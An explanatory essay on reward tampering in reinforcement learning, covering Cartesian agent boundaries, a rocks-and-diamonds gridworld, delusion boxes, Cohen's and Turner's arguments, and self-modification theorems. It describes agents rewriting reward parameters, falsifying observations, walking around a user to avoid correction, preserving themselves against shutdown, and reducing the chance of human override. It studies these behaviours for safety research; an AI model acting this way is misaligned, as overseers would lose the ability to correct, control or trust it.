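# Why proofs that an AI agent will not tamper with its reward assume a boundary between agent and world

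## What does an anti-tampering guarantee promise, and what is a Cartesian boundary?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number produced by a reward function, which designers write or train in the hope that an agent that collects a lot of reward will also have done the job they had in mind. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that produces this number, so the reward no longer reflects how well the agent did the job.

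An agent can tamper with its reward in two ways. In reward-function tampering, it changes the reward function, or the feedback that trains it, in ways the designers did not intend. In reward-input tampering, it leaves the function alone but falsifies its inputs. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. Both kinds of tampering involve a gap between the implemented reward function, which is the program or process that actually produces the reward, and the intended reward function, which is the one the designers want the agent to serve.

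An anti-tampering guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions, an agent cannot influence its reward process or has no incentive to do so. One of these assumptions is that the agent cannot reach some part of the system: the reward program, the rule that learns it, the record of observations, or the agent's own computation. But a real agent runs on a computer in the same world as all of these.

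### The loop and its missing machinery

The textbook model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, described in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In this model, an agent and its environment interact at discrete time steps. At step t, the environment is in a state Sₜ and the agent picks an action Aₜ. One step later, the agent receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and the environment moves to a new state Sₜ₊₁. The function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of next state s′ and reward r after action a in state s. The agent aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards over time. If the agent cannot see the whole state, a variant of the model gives it an observation Oₜ instead, such as a camera image.

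The reward here is a value that comes out of p. No variable stands for the program that computes it, the memory cell that holds it or the cable that carries it, so no action in the model can alter any of them. Sutton and Barto acknowledge that natural and artificial learners presumably compute their rewards inside their own bodies, but they still treat the computation as external to the agent, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". Their boundary marks the limit of what the agent absolutely controls, not of what it knows. An agent may know exactly how its reward function works and still find the task hard, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still find it hard to solve.

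That "must" is a sensible rule for writing down a problem, but it gives no reason why a machine would comply. Placing the reward computation in the environment also does little to protect it, since the agent acts on the environment. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, call the missing premise the secure feedback assumption, which is that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward. They also point out that rewards in the standard model both measure how well the agent performs the task and provide the signal it learns from. The agent cannot change the measure, but it may well be able to change the signal, because whatever produces the signal is in the same causally connected world as the agent. In the simulated rooms that Kumar and colleagues built to study this, the difference in position between two blocks stores the reward, and the agent can push the blocks.

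### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

The Cartesian boundary is the modelling assumption that agent and environment are separate and affect each other only through fixed action and observation channels. It is named after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. *Cartesian agent*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, gives the usual formalisation, in which the agent and the environment are two Turing machines that read each other's output. A companion entry, *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, gives the example of a psychedelic mushroom, which violates the boundary because it changes how a person thinks as well as what the person sees. An agent that drops an anvil on its own head also violates the boundary, because the anvil can stop it from thinking. In a Cartesian world, the anvil could only change what the agent senses.

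Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, has the boundary built in. AIXI considers every environment program q that would have printed the observations and rewards so far. It weights each program by 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under those weights. The candidate environments are all computable and AIXI is not, which is why Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the agent as made of a different and more powerful sort of stuff than its environment. For the same reason, no environment that AIXI considers can contain AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that if the real world does contain another AIXI, any analysis that assumes the true environment is among the candidates no longer applies.

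The boundary protects only what is on the agent's side of it, which may not include the reward. Some of AIXI's candidate programs describe worlds in which a device computes the reward and the agent's actions can affect that device. But if a designer puts the agent's standard for judging outcomes on the agent's side, along with its reasoning and its model of the world, then neither events in the environment nor the agent's actions can alter them. We can then treat them as fixed in the proof.

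An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it acts on, with no boundary separating the two. The environment runs the agent's computation and can change it. Demski and Garrabrant list four complications. First, an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels, because its choice is itself a fact about the environment, which may also contain copies of the agent. Second, the agent is smaller than the environment, so it cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of it. Third, it can reason about and improve itself, but may change its goals in the process. Fourth, it is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, and these parts can be modified by other things and can work against each other.

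The word "Cartesian" now also describes working systems. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to agents in which a language model, the learned core, connects to an engineered runtime through a symbolic interface. Engineers built this boundary, and whether anything crosses it outside that interface depends on the software.

### A gridworld with its reward function on the floor

Everitt and colleagues test their proposals on a small grid that holds one diamond, two rocks, a goal area, a wall tile, a user tile and two reward-parameter tiles. The agent pushes a rock or the diamond by walking into it. It can walk over the user tile and the parameter tiles but not over the wall. It is meant to gather diamonds, and rocks in the goal area count against it.

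The parameters Θ_diamond and Θ_rock each take the value −1 or +1, and together they are the implemented reward function. At time t the agent observes the reward

Rₜ = Θ_diamond,ₜ × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock,ₜ × (rocks in the goal area).

When the agent stands on a parameter tile, that parameter's sign flips. When it visits the user tile, the user sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. These values start out reversed, with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. With both rocks in the goal area and the diamond elsewhere, the initial reward function therefore gives +2 at every step, while the intended one gives −2.

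The agent starts in the top row, with the wall on its right and the user tile directly below, so its first move is either down onto the user tile or left to go around it. The parameter tiles are at the lower left, and the goal area is at the top right. The designers count on the agent not to walk around the user or visit the parameter tiles. Both count as reward-function tampering, because walking around the user keeps the wrong reward function in force and visiting the parameter tiles rewrites the function.

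Without those two conditions, nothing would count as tampering. If the tiles had no labels, the environment would be an ordinary Markov decision process in which some cells change what the objects are worth, and stepping on them would be a move like any other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell from a standard Markov decision process alone whether an agent tampers with its reward function. Someone has to specify which part of the environment counts as that function and what the designers assumed about it.

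### Cannot, has no reason to, does not learn to

A guarantee for this board could promise that the agent cannot tamper, meaning that no sequence of actions available to it has an unintended effect on the reward process. A wall around the parameter tiles would not be enough, since the agent could still walk around the user and avoid correction. This promise would hold whatever the agent's objective, but a single overlooked route would break it. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working as agents become more capable, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences.

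Under a different guarantee, the agent can reach the tiles but has no incentive to use them. An agent has an instrumental incentive to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would raise its objective. An agent that cannot influence its reward process therefore has no instrumental incentive to do so, but an agent that can move anywhere on the board may also lack that incentive. This guarantee depends on the designers being right about which objective the agent actually optimises and about the causal structure around it. If they are, greater capability does not weaken the guarantee, because a better planner is only better at pursuing an objective that tampering does not serve.

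The agent might still tamper by accident, for example by crossing a parameter tile on its way to a rock, and Everitt and colleagues leave side effects to future work. The guarantee also doesn't cover motives in the everyday sense. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives of this kind, which concern whether optimal policies would benefit from control over a variable, from intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

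The remaining promise is that the learning algorithm does not teach the agent to tamper. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, define this in two ways for agents that learn from approval, a supervisor's rating of a proposed action. Training has aligned convergence incentives if, in the limit, it produces a policy that maximises true approval. It has aligned update incentives if, in every state, the expected update does not lower expected true approval. The convergence definition leaves out exploration and generalisation, so it does not cover everything a trained network might do in new situations.

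This promise needs an assumption about the errors that tampering can introduce. If the corruption function, which maps the true feedback to the feedback the agent observes, could be anything, learning would be impossible. It might, for instance, replace every rating with the same constant. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption only adds an offset, so the agent sees d + c_s instead of the true rating d, where c_s may depend on the state s but not on the action the agent asks about. This assumption allows a button that raises every rating by ten points but rules out a bribe that raises the rating of one particular action.

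### How to read a causal influence diagram

Many proofs about incentives use a causal influence diagram, a graph of causes and effects that has no loops and marks the agent's decisions and objectives. Squares are decisions, diamonds are utilities, and circles are everything else. The agent maximises the expected sum of the utilities. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may causally affect Y. A dotted arrow from X to a decision means that the agent has the value of X when it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that recommends posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, posts and opinions both affect the number of clicks, and clicks are the utility.

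An agent can have an instrumental incentive to influence X only if a directed path runs from one of its decisions through X to a utility node. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains why both halves of the path are necessary. If no path runs from the decision to X, the decision cannot affect X, so X_d (the value X would take under decision d) equals X for every d. If no path runs from X to a utility node, the agent cannot gain utility by changing X. In the recommender, a path runs from posts through the user's opinions to clicks, so the diagram allows an incentive to manipulate those opinions.

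Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that this criterion is sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision. If the path is missing, no model that fits the diagram contains the incentive (soundness), and if the path is there, at least one does (completeness). The theorem also covers a task with many steps, like the gridworld, if the single decision is the choice of a whole policy.

"At least one" is a weak result, because an arrow means only that one variable may affect another. Suppose an implemented reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state. The diagram still has a path from the agent's action through the reward function to the reward, but the agent has nothing to gain by tampering. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists. Showing that an agent would tamper requires the actual rewards and transitions, such as those in the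 rocks and diamonds example, where a plain reward maximiser does tamper.

An anti-tampering guarantee needs negative conclusions, which come from arrows missing from a causal diagram, and each missing arrow is an assumption about the world. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) says that a directed path should lead from X to Y if and only if an outside intervention on X could affect Y. In its diagram of an ordinary Markov decision process, the action A₁ affects the state S₂, the state affects the reward R₂, and the reward function never changes. But a physical system computes that function, and that system is part of the world and can be modified. Once the implemented reward function has its own node, Θ₂, the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ appears beside A₁ → S₂ → R₂, the path the designers want the agent to use. If a modeller instead counts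 Θ₂ as part of the state, the two paths look like one.

Even a more detailed diagram keeps the Cartesian boundary at the decision node. This node has no mechanism of its own; the agent supplies the policy, and the arrows into the node carry only information. The notation has no arrow for an event that changes how the agent computes its choice, as a mushroom or an anvil might. A modeller can therefore treat the reward program as an object in the world while assuming that nothing in the world can alter the agent's reasoning about it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on well-defined action and observation channels. They also assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's chosen actions, so the diagram has no arrow from the reward function to a later state. Somebody would have to check this privacy assumption for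 a reward program that takes up memory and processor time on the agent's own machine.

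## Why would a reward maximiser tamper with a reward it can reach?

A plain reward maximiser picks the policy with the highest expected total of observed reward. If its actions can change the program or signal that determines that total, the best policy may include changing it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a board-game agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its score. Researchers often call this wireheading. Everitt and colleagues compare it to experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre, and forgot to eat and sleep.

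Wireheading is narrower than reward hacking, which covers any exploitation of a flawed reward. In wireheading, the agent interferes with the measurement of its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with cases where the reward function correctly measures what its designers built it to measure but is a poor guide to what they wanted. Some cases are hard to classify. For example, a robot gripper learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The paper lists this as reward hacking, but a designer who had assumed that the camera would have a clear view could just as well call it reward-input tampering.

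### When actions can change the reward function

Everitt and colleagues model the problem as a Markov decision process with a modifiable reward function. They add two variables to the ordinary model: Θ\* is the intended reward function, and Θₜ is the implemented one at time t. In state Sₜ the agent observes the reward

Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

while the intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ\*). Between time steps, the implemented function changes with probability P(Θₜ₊₁ | Θₜ, Θ\*, Sₜ, Aₜ). The action Aₜ appears in this expression because the agent may alter the function, and Θ\* appears because the user may correct it.

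An action can raise the sum of observed rewards through the state S₂, when the agent moves a diamond, or through Θ₂, when the agent changes how much reward the objects give. A change to Θ₂ carries over into Θ₃ and later reward functions unless something reverses it, so one action can increase rewards for the rest of the episode. The user benefits from where the diamonds and rocks end up, and rarely from the parameters, but a unit of reward adds the same amount to the sum either way. An agent that used Θ₁ to score its whole future would have a different objective, and some of the guarantees against tampering rely on that change.

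On the rocks and diamonds board, the agent can get more reward by tampering. The table gives the highest reward per step the agent can reach under each setting of the parameters, if the goal area has room for the diamond and both rocks.

| Diamond and rock parameters | Best contents of the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 (initial) | two rocks | 2 | −2 |
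| +1 and −1 (corrected) | one diamond | 1 | 1 |
| +1 and +1 (altered) | one diamond, two rocks | 3 | −1 |

The corrected function is the only one under which the agent does the intended job, but it yields the least reward. A reward maximiser therefore loses reward by accepting the correction and gets the most by setting both parameters to +1, as Everitt and colleagues find an optimal agent does. If only two objects fit in the goal area, the altered and initial functions both yield a reward of 2, which is still more than the corrected function yields.

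A better initial reward function would not solve this. If the board started with the correct parameters, the agent could still raise its reward from 1 to 3 by flipping the rock parameter. Watching whether the agent visits the user would not help either. From the starting square, the quickest way to set both parameters to +1 takes four moves. The agent moves down onto the user tile, where it accepts the correction, then down twice more and left onto the rock parameter, which undoes half of the correction.

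Tampering takes time, so whether it earns more reward than obeying depends on the length of the episode. Suppose an obedient agent needs 10 steps to deliver the diamond, while a tampering agent needs 30 steps to alter the parameters and deliver everything. Even if the tampering agent collects no reward on the way, it earns more in total in any episode longer than 40 steps.

The gain from tampering can be much larger than 3 against 1. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes a gridworld with a tile that lets the agent modify its own sensors. Once it does, every observation carries the largest reward the program allows, about 10¹⁶, which is far more than the agent could earn there in any ordinary way.

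### The delusion box

On the rocks and diamonds board, the agent changes the reward function but always sees the objects where they really are. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents that can falsify what they see. A delusion box sits between the world and the agent's sensors and applies a function d to each observation. At first, d leaves observations unchanged, but the agent writes the code for d as part of its action.

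Ring and Orseau compared four agents modelled on AIXI, which differ only in their utility functions and in how they weight future time steps. They present most of their results as "statements" with supporting "arguments", which are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. They also assume that each learning agent has explored enough to assign a high enough probability, p, to the box existing.

For the reinforcement-learning agent, utility is the reward in its latest observation, a number between 0 and 1. If the box exists, the agent can program it to deliver 1 at every step, so using the box is worth more than p per step. Let r̄ be the expected reward per step if the box exists and the agent leaves it alone. Even if a world without a box would pay the full reward of 1, leaving the box alone is worth less than p·r̄ + (1 − p). The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

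p > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work gives a reward of 0.5 per step, the agent needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work gives 0.9, the agent needs to be about 91% sure. A higher reward for the task delays the switch to tampering but does not prevent it, unless the task gives the maximum reward.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, only once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose the shortest sequence of observations that would show this takes 3 steps, and reaching the goal without the box takes 10. The agent uses the box if p exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation, so it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence.

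The knowledge-seeking agent gets utility for ruling out as many candidate environments as it can. It cannot learn anything about the world behind the box from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of this agent, which already knows the true environment, will not use the box consistently. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. But an agent that only gathers knowledge has no reason to fetch diamonds or do any other job, so this result is of little use to a designer with a particular task in mind.

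The goal-seeking agent's utility function is part of the agent, on its side of the Cartesian boundary, and in this first set-up nothing in the world can alter it. The agent still fails at its task because the function takes observations as input and the agent controls those observations. Protecting the utility function is therefore not enough if the agent can still manipulate the observations, so some designs define utility over the agent's beliefs about the world instead.

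Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the code is either the original reinforcement-learning program or a "simpleton" that makes the delusion box deliver a reward of 0. An optimal agent receives a reward of 1 exactly when its original code is intact, so it behaves just like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Once such an agent controls its reward, it only has to keep that control, which anyone who might switch it off or correct it threatens. Part of the boundary remains even here, because the code is stored in the environment but executed by an outside device with unlimited speed, and the inner environment cannot access the program in the delusion box.

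### Can the agent learn what the reward stands for?

For the reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box, the reward signal is the goal by definition. A designer might prefer the agent to treat a high reward as evidence that something in the world is going well, and to work out what that is. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an idealised agent of this kind can never separate the reward signal from what it is meant to report. The agent may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the designers, and "no observation can refute that".

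In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent starts with no model of the world and must learn which actions raise the number.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far. Its reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera picks up. These hypotheses predict different rewards only if something comes between the box and the camera, such as a card with "1" written on it. If the agent holds up the card while the box displays 0.6, the first hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the second predicts 1, and the agent receives 1. No such test can favour the first hypothesis, because the agent can learn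 only from the reward that reaches it.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Cohen and Hutter, has a similar pair of hypotheses, in which the reward equals either the number that someone enters at a keyboard or how satisfied the operators are. Cohen and Hutter point out that an agent that weighs both by their probability would benefit from experimenting to find out which is right. This can be worthwhile even when the agent thinks a hypothesis is unlikely to be true. Suppose the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1%, and that, if that hypothesis is true, the card would raise its reward from 0.6 to 1 for the next 10,000 steps. The expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 40, while trying the card for one step loses at most 1 in reward.

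The argument depends on several assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about how its environment works, including where its reward comes from.
2. Its prior beliefs are not heavily weighted against the hypothesis that the signal is what counts.
3. It plans under uncertainty and understands the value of running a test.
4. The test is cheap under both hypotheses.
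5. Some sequence of actions open to the agent would give it control of the signal.
6. If people try to stop it, it can defeat them. This matters only for the further claim that the agent would keep control of its reward.

A designer can try to make any of these assumptions fail. The fourth fails if the operators are watching and would shut the agent down at the first sign of a card. The fifth fails if the agent cannot affect the camera, which is a physical version of the Cartesian boundary. Cohen and Hutter's proposal changes how the agent plans under uncertainty. Their pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst value that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it. As long as the operator-satisfaction hypothesis is among these, taking over the keyboard has a low value because it would not satisfy the operators, so the agent has no reason to run the test. Cohen and colleagues also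 discuss risk aversion, short planning horizons and imitation of humans as ways around the problem, and raise concerns about each.

### Do trained agents aim at reward?

So far, we have defined the agent as a reward maximiser. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that training with reward need not produce such an agent. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. In a 2023 note, Turner limited the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. These methods adjust a network to make actions that led to high reward more likely, without learning a model of the world to plan with.

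In Turner's example, a person presses a reward button whenever an agent puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and these are probably about trash, cans and how to grip things. Later, the agent learns that the button exists and that pressing it would change its future behaviour. Training has never strengthened computations about getting the button pressed, so nothing in the agent favours pressing it. If the agent aims to put trash away, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the agent to press the button instead of putting trash away.

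Some theorems show that certain learning algorithms converge to a reward-maximising policy. Turner replies that their conditions do not hold for a general agent in the real world, because an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. Turner also rejects the argument that, because training selects for high reward, it must produce agents that seek reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

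Turner accepts that AIXI would take over its reward, since AIXI is explicitly a reward maximiser, but doubts that any real training process approaches it. The disagreement is therefore about which agents training produces. The gridworld and delusion box results hold for the agents they describe.

A defender of Cohen and colleagues can reply with the example of an agent that does well at a long series of unfamiliar video games. In each new game, the agent can learn what counts as success only from the reward. To do well, it has to form hypotheses about what produces the reward and act on them, which amounts to pursuing reward whatever its deeper motive. The counter-argument is that an agent can use the score to find out what a game is about without wanting to get a score by cheating. A monk may predict that a drug would feel better than any meditation and still refuse it. A good model of where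 reward comes from makes tampering possible, but whether the agent tampers also depends on what it wants, which the video-game argument does not establish.

Language models complicate Turner's argument. The 2022 essay relied partly on the idea that an agent learns to care about trash before it has any thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. A language model has already read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since conceded this point and now considers reward seeking more likely, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

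An agent may also tamper without seeking reward. In a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope says that an AI would probably want control of the reward button to stop anyone from using it to change its values. If a language model edits the code that scores it, we cannot tell from the edit alone whether the model was seeking reward or protecting some other goal.

Turner's objection applies mainly to the promise that an agent has no reason to tamper, because a proof about incentives holds only if the agent optimises the objective named in the proof. The objection does not affect a guarantee that the agent cannot tamper. If training does not reliably produce agents that maximise observed reward, the prediction that they will tamper loses its main premise. But designers who replace observed reward with a safer objective also cannot assume that training will produce an agent that maximises the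 safer one. They would need evidence about what training strengthens, which is the subject of the third kind of promise, that the agent does not learn to tamper. Uesato and colleagues define this promise in two ways, one based on the policy that training reaches in the limit and the other on the expected effect of each update. Turner's doubts about exploration apply more to the first definition.

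## Does judging the future by the present reward function make a boundary unnecessary?

A plain reward maximiser tampers because it values each future step by whatever reward function will be in force at that step. If it instead valued every step by its current reward function, rewriting that function would bring it no extra reward, so designers could leave the reward program within the agent's reach. This design, called current-reward-function optimisation, is the strongest case against the view that anti-tampering guarantees need a boundary.

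At time k, in an episode that ends at time m, a plain reward maximiser maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ).

A current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

The plain maximiser predicts which numbers its reward program will produce. The current-reward-function agent predicts future states and runs its present reward program on each, so it needs a reward function it can run on predicted states. A person who presses a reward button after seeing the results does not provide one, so a designer would first have to train a model of that person's judgements.

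In Everitt and colleagues' 2019 influence diagram for this design, the path from the agent's action through Θ₂ to the reward R₂ is gone because every reward depends on Θ₁, which is set before the agent first acts.

### The Gödel machine

The idea goes back at least to Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, which describes a program that can rewrite all of its own software. The software starts with a problem solver, such as an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, and a proof searcher. The searcher looks for a candidate rewrite together with a proof that

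utility of making the rewrite now > utility of keeping the present software.

Utility here is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. When the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any of the software, including the searcher and the utility function. Keeping the present software includes the option of finding a better rewrite later, so the machine does not automatically take the first small improvement.

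Schmidhuber considers whether the machine could switch to a bogus utility function that assigns large rewards. It would first have to prove that the switch was useful according to its present utility function. A function that scores everything highly would lead the machine to neglect whatever the present one rewards, so the proof would normally fail.

But the machine cannot rewrite the hardwired rule that determines how each computing step changes the memory, or alter the clock and inputs, which the hardware reserves. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the reward arrives as two bits of memory that only external inputs can change. The proofs rely on axioms that describe this hardware. Schmidhuber acknowledges that physical hardware makes errors and suggests that a realistic machine would prove its theorems only with some probability.

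Keeping the utility function also gives little protection if that function only adds up reward inputs. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which the best policy is to keep repeating, as fast as possible and forever, one action that stimulates a pleasure centre. A Gödel machine might then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to save time. This rewrite passes the test because it has higher expected utility under the present utility function.

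### Three ways to value a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can rewrite themselves at any time. In its model, each action both acts on the world and selects the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. A policy here is a complete rule for choosing actions from past experience, so ordinary learning does not count as a rewrite. The model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers, because an agent that refuses harmful rewrites when every rewrite is available will also refuse them when only a few are.

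Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A bug in the interface lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it sends the command depends on how it values the future:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present function and assumes that its present policy will choose all later actions.
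- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present function, but predicts that later actions will come from whatever policy it has by then.

Suppose good chess earns 0.6 per step, arbitrary moves earn 0.1, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. After the rewrite, every move looks equally good to the agent, so it plays arbitrary moves from the next step on.

| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of the rewrite | Choice |
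|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | plays on |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. For a hedonistic agent, setting the utility function to a constant 1 is always optimal, because no policy can be worth more than full utility at every step. This holds even if the agent correctly predicts how the rewrite will change its later behaviour.

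An ignorant agent assigns a plan the same value whether or not it includes a rewrite, so an optimal ignorant agent may make the rewrite or not. It could therefore damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues observe that designers who assume actions can never affect the agent itself will typically build an ignorant agent. Such an agent plans as if it had a Cartesian boundary, which puts it at risk if the boundary does not exist.

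The theorem about realistic agents is the anti-tampering guarantee. If the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic standard, then every policy it goes on to adopt will choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function. The proof goes step by step:

1. Assume that the policy in force at time t chooses optimally by the original utility function. Its choice includes the policy for time t + 1.
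2. Suppose it chose a new policy that would act suboptimally after some possible observation. After every other observation, the new policy could at best match the original one, which is optimal.
3. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so the new policy has a strictly lower expected utility than the original one.
4. The agent could have kept the original policy, so choosing the new one was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The policy at t + 1 must therefore also choose optimally, and the same argument applies to the step after that.

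The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to compute the same moves faster. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent will not modify itself if it requires a strict gain in value to do so. But Everitt and colleagues point out that this argument also covers an ignorant agent, which stays intact only because it leaves itself alone when there is nothing to gain. The 2016 theorem holds however a realistic agent breaks ties.

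Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", since these agents maximise exactly the quantity that defines good performance. The theorem adds that this still holds when the agent can rewrite itself, provided that neither the utility function nor the agent's predictions of its observations depend on its rewrites. Everitt and colleagues consider the condition on predictions reasonable "if some integrity of the agent's internals is assumed". So the proof that the agent will leave its internals in working order already assumes some protection for them.

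The guarantee also holds only for histories that the agent's own choices can produce. The agent may adopt a policy that would make it act badly in situations that should never arise. This is harmless in a perfect model, but a memory fault could put a physical agent in one of these situations.

### Planning for a change of objective, or ignoring it

Even if an agent never rewrites its reward function, someone else may. On the rocks and diamonds board, the agent could push rocks into the goal area, accept a correction from the user, and then have to clear the rocks out to make room for the diamond. Everitt and colleagues (2021) call such behaviour time-inconsistent (TI). They distinguish TI-considering agents, which take later changes of objective into account when they plan, from TI-ignoring agents, which plan as if no change will come. TI-considering agents are the same as the realistic agents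 of 2016.

A TI-considering agent plans backwards. It first works out the best last action for every combination of state and reward function, then moves back one step at a time, assuming that each later action will serve the reward function in force at that time. But it scores the results by its present function. Although Θ₂ no longer affects the score directly, it affects the next action, which affects the next state and so the score. The agent therefore has a reason to care about Θ₂.

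A TI-ignoring agent compares whole policies by how well each would score under its present reward function if the agent followed it to the end. It does not need to predict future reward functions. At the next step, it repeats the calculation with whatever reward function it then has.

The table gives the scores on the rocks and diamonds board when the goal area has room for all three objects. Both agents start with the wrong reward function, which gives +1 for each rock and −1 for the diamond.

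| What happens to the reward function | What the agent then gathers | Score per step, TI-considering | Score per step, TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | two rocks | 2 | 2 |
| The user corrects it | one diamond | −1 | 2 |
| The agent sets both parameters to +1 | one diamond, two rocks | 1 | 2 |

The scores apply once the objects are in place. A TI-considering agent earns only 1 per step if it sets both parameters to +1, the best choice for a plain reward maximiser, because the initial function gives negative reward for the diamond. So the agent leaves the parameters alone. But it also avoids the user, because a correction would lead its later self to remove rocks and fetch the diamond. It keeps the wrong reward function and gathers rocks, as Everitt and colleagues find for the optimal agent.

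The TI-ignoring agent expects to end up with two rocks in every case. Walking around the user would add two moves for no benefit, so it takes the direct route across the user tile. The user then corrects the reward function, and the agent replans and gathers the diamond as intended. It never goes near the parameter tiles, which lie off its route.

This success depends partly on the layout of the board. A TI-ignoring agent neither avoids nor seeks correction, so if the user stood a few steps off the direct route, the agent would walk past and gather rocks until the user came to it. It would also walk over a parameter tile that lay on the direct route, just as the ignorant agent of 2016 might carelessly damage its own circuits.

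Everitt and colleagues state the two results as claims:

- The only instrumental goal that a TI-considering agent can have for its reward function is to preserve it, provided that the function is private, uninformative about how the world works, and state-based.
- A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, provided that the function is private and state-based.

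Preserving the function means that any policy that is optimal for the later function is also optimal for the present one. An agent can therefore change the code and still preserve the function, for instance by doubling every reward.

The claim about TI-considering agents rules out self-serving rewrites, but not tampering, since the agent still walks around the user. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that goal-directed systems would generally try to preserve their goals, as this agent does. Everitt and colleagues list related problems with realistic agents in the 2016 paper. An agent meant to learn its utility function over time will have an incentive to stop learning and keep the first version. An agent made to explore by taking random actions may turn exploration off, because random actions usually lower expected utility.

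Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that this applies to human oversight in general. If an agent treats its goal as settled and does not count catching mistakes as a benefit of oversight, it expects to achieve less of its goal when people might override it. It therefore benefits from making an override less likely, but has an incentive to act only if some way of doing so would gain it more than it loses. Clark points out that even a goal of protecting human welfare would not remove this incentive, because an agent can make people less likely to overrule it without harming anyone. Clark accepts that it is disputed how common such agents are, and that an agent uncertain of its goal may prefer to defer to people under certain conditions.

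On the board, a TI-considering agent that somehow received the correction would protect the correct function just as firmly. Everitt and colleagues therefore say the choice between the designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. If designers choose the TI-ignoring agent, they have to protect the function themselves against faults, intruders and accidental changes by the agent. They no longer need a boundary to stop the agent from deliberately rewriting the function, but they may still need one against these other threats.

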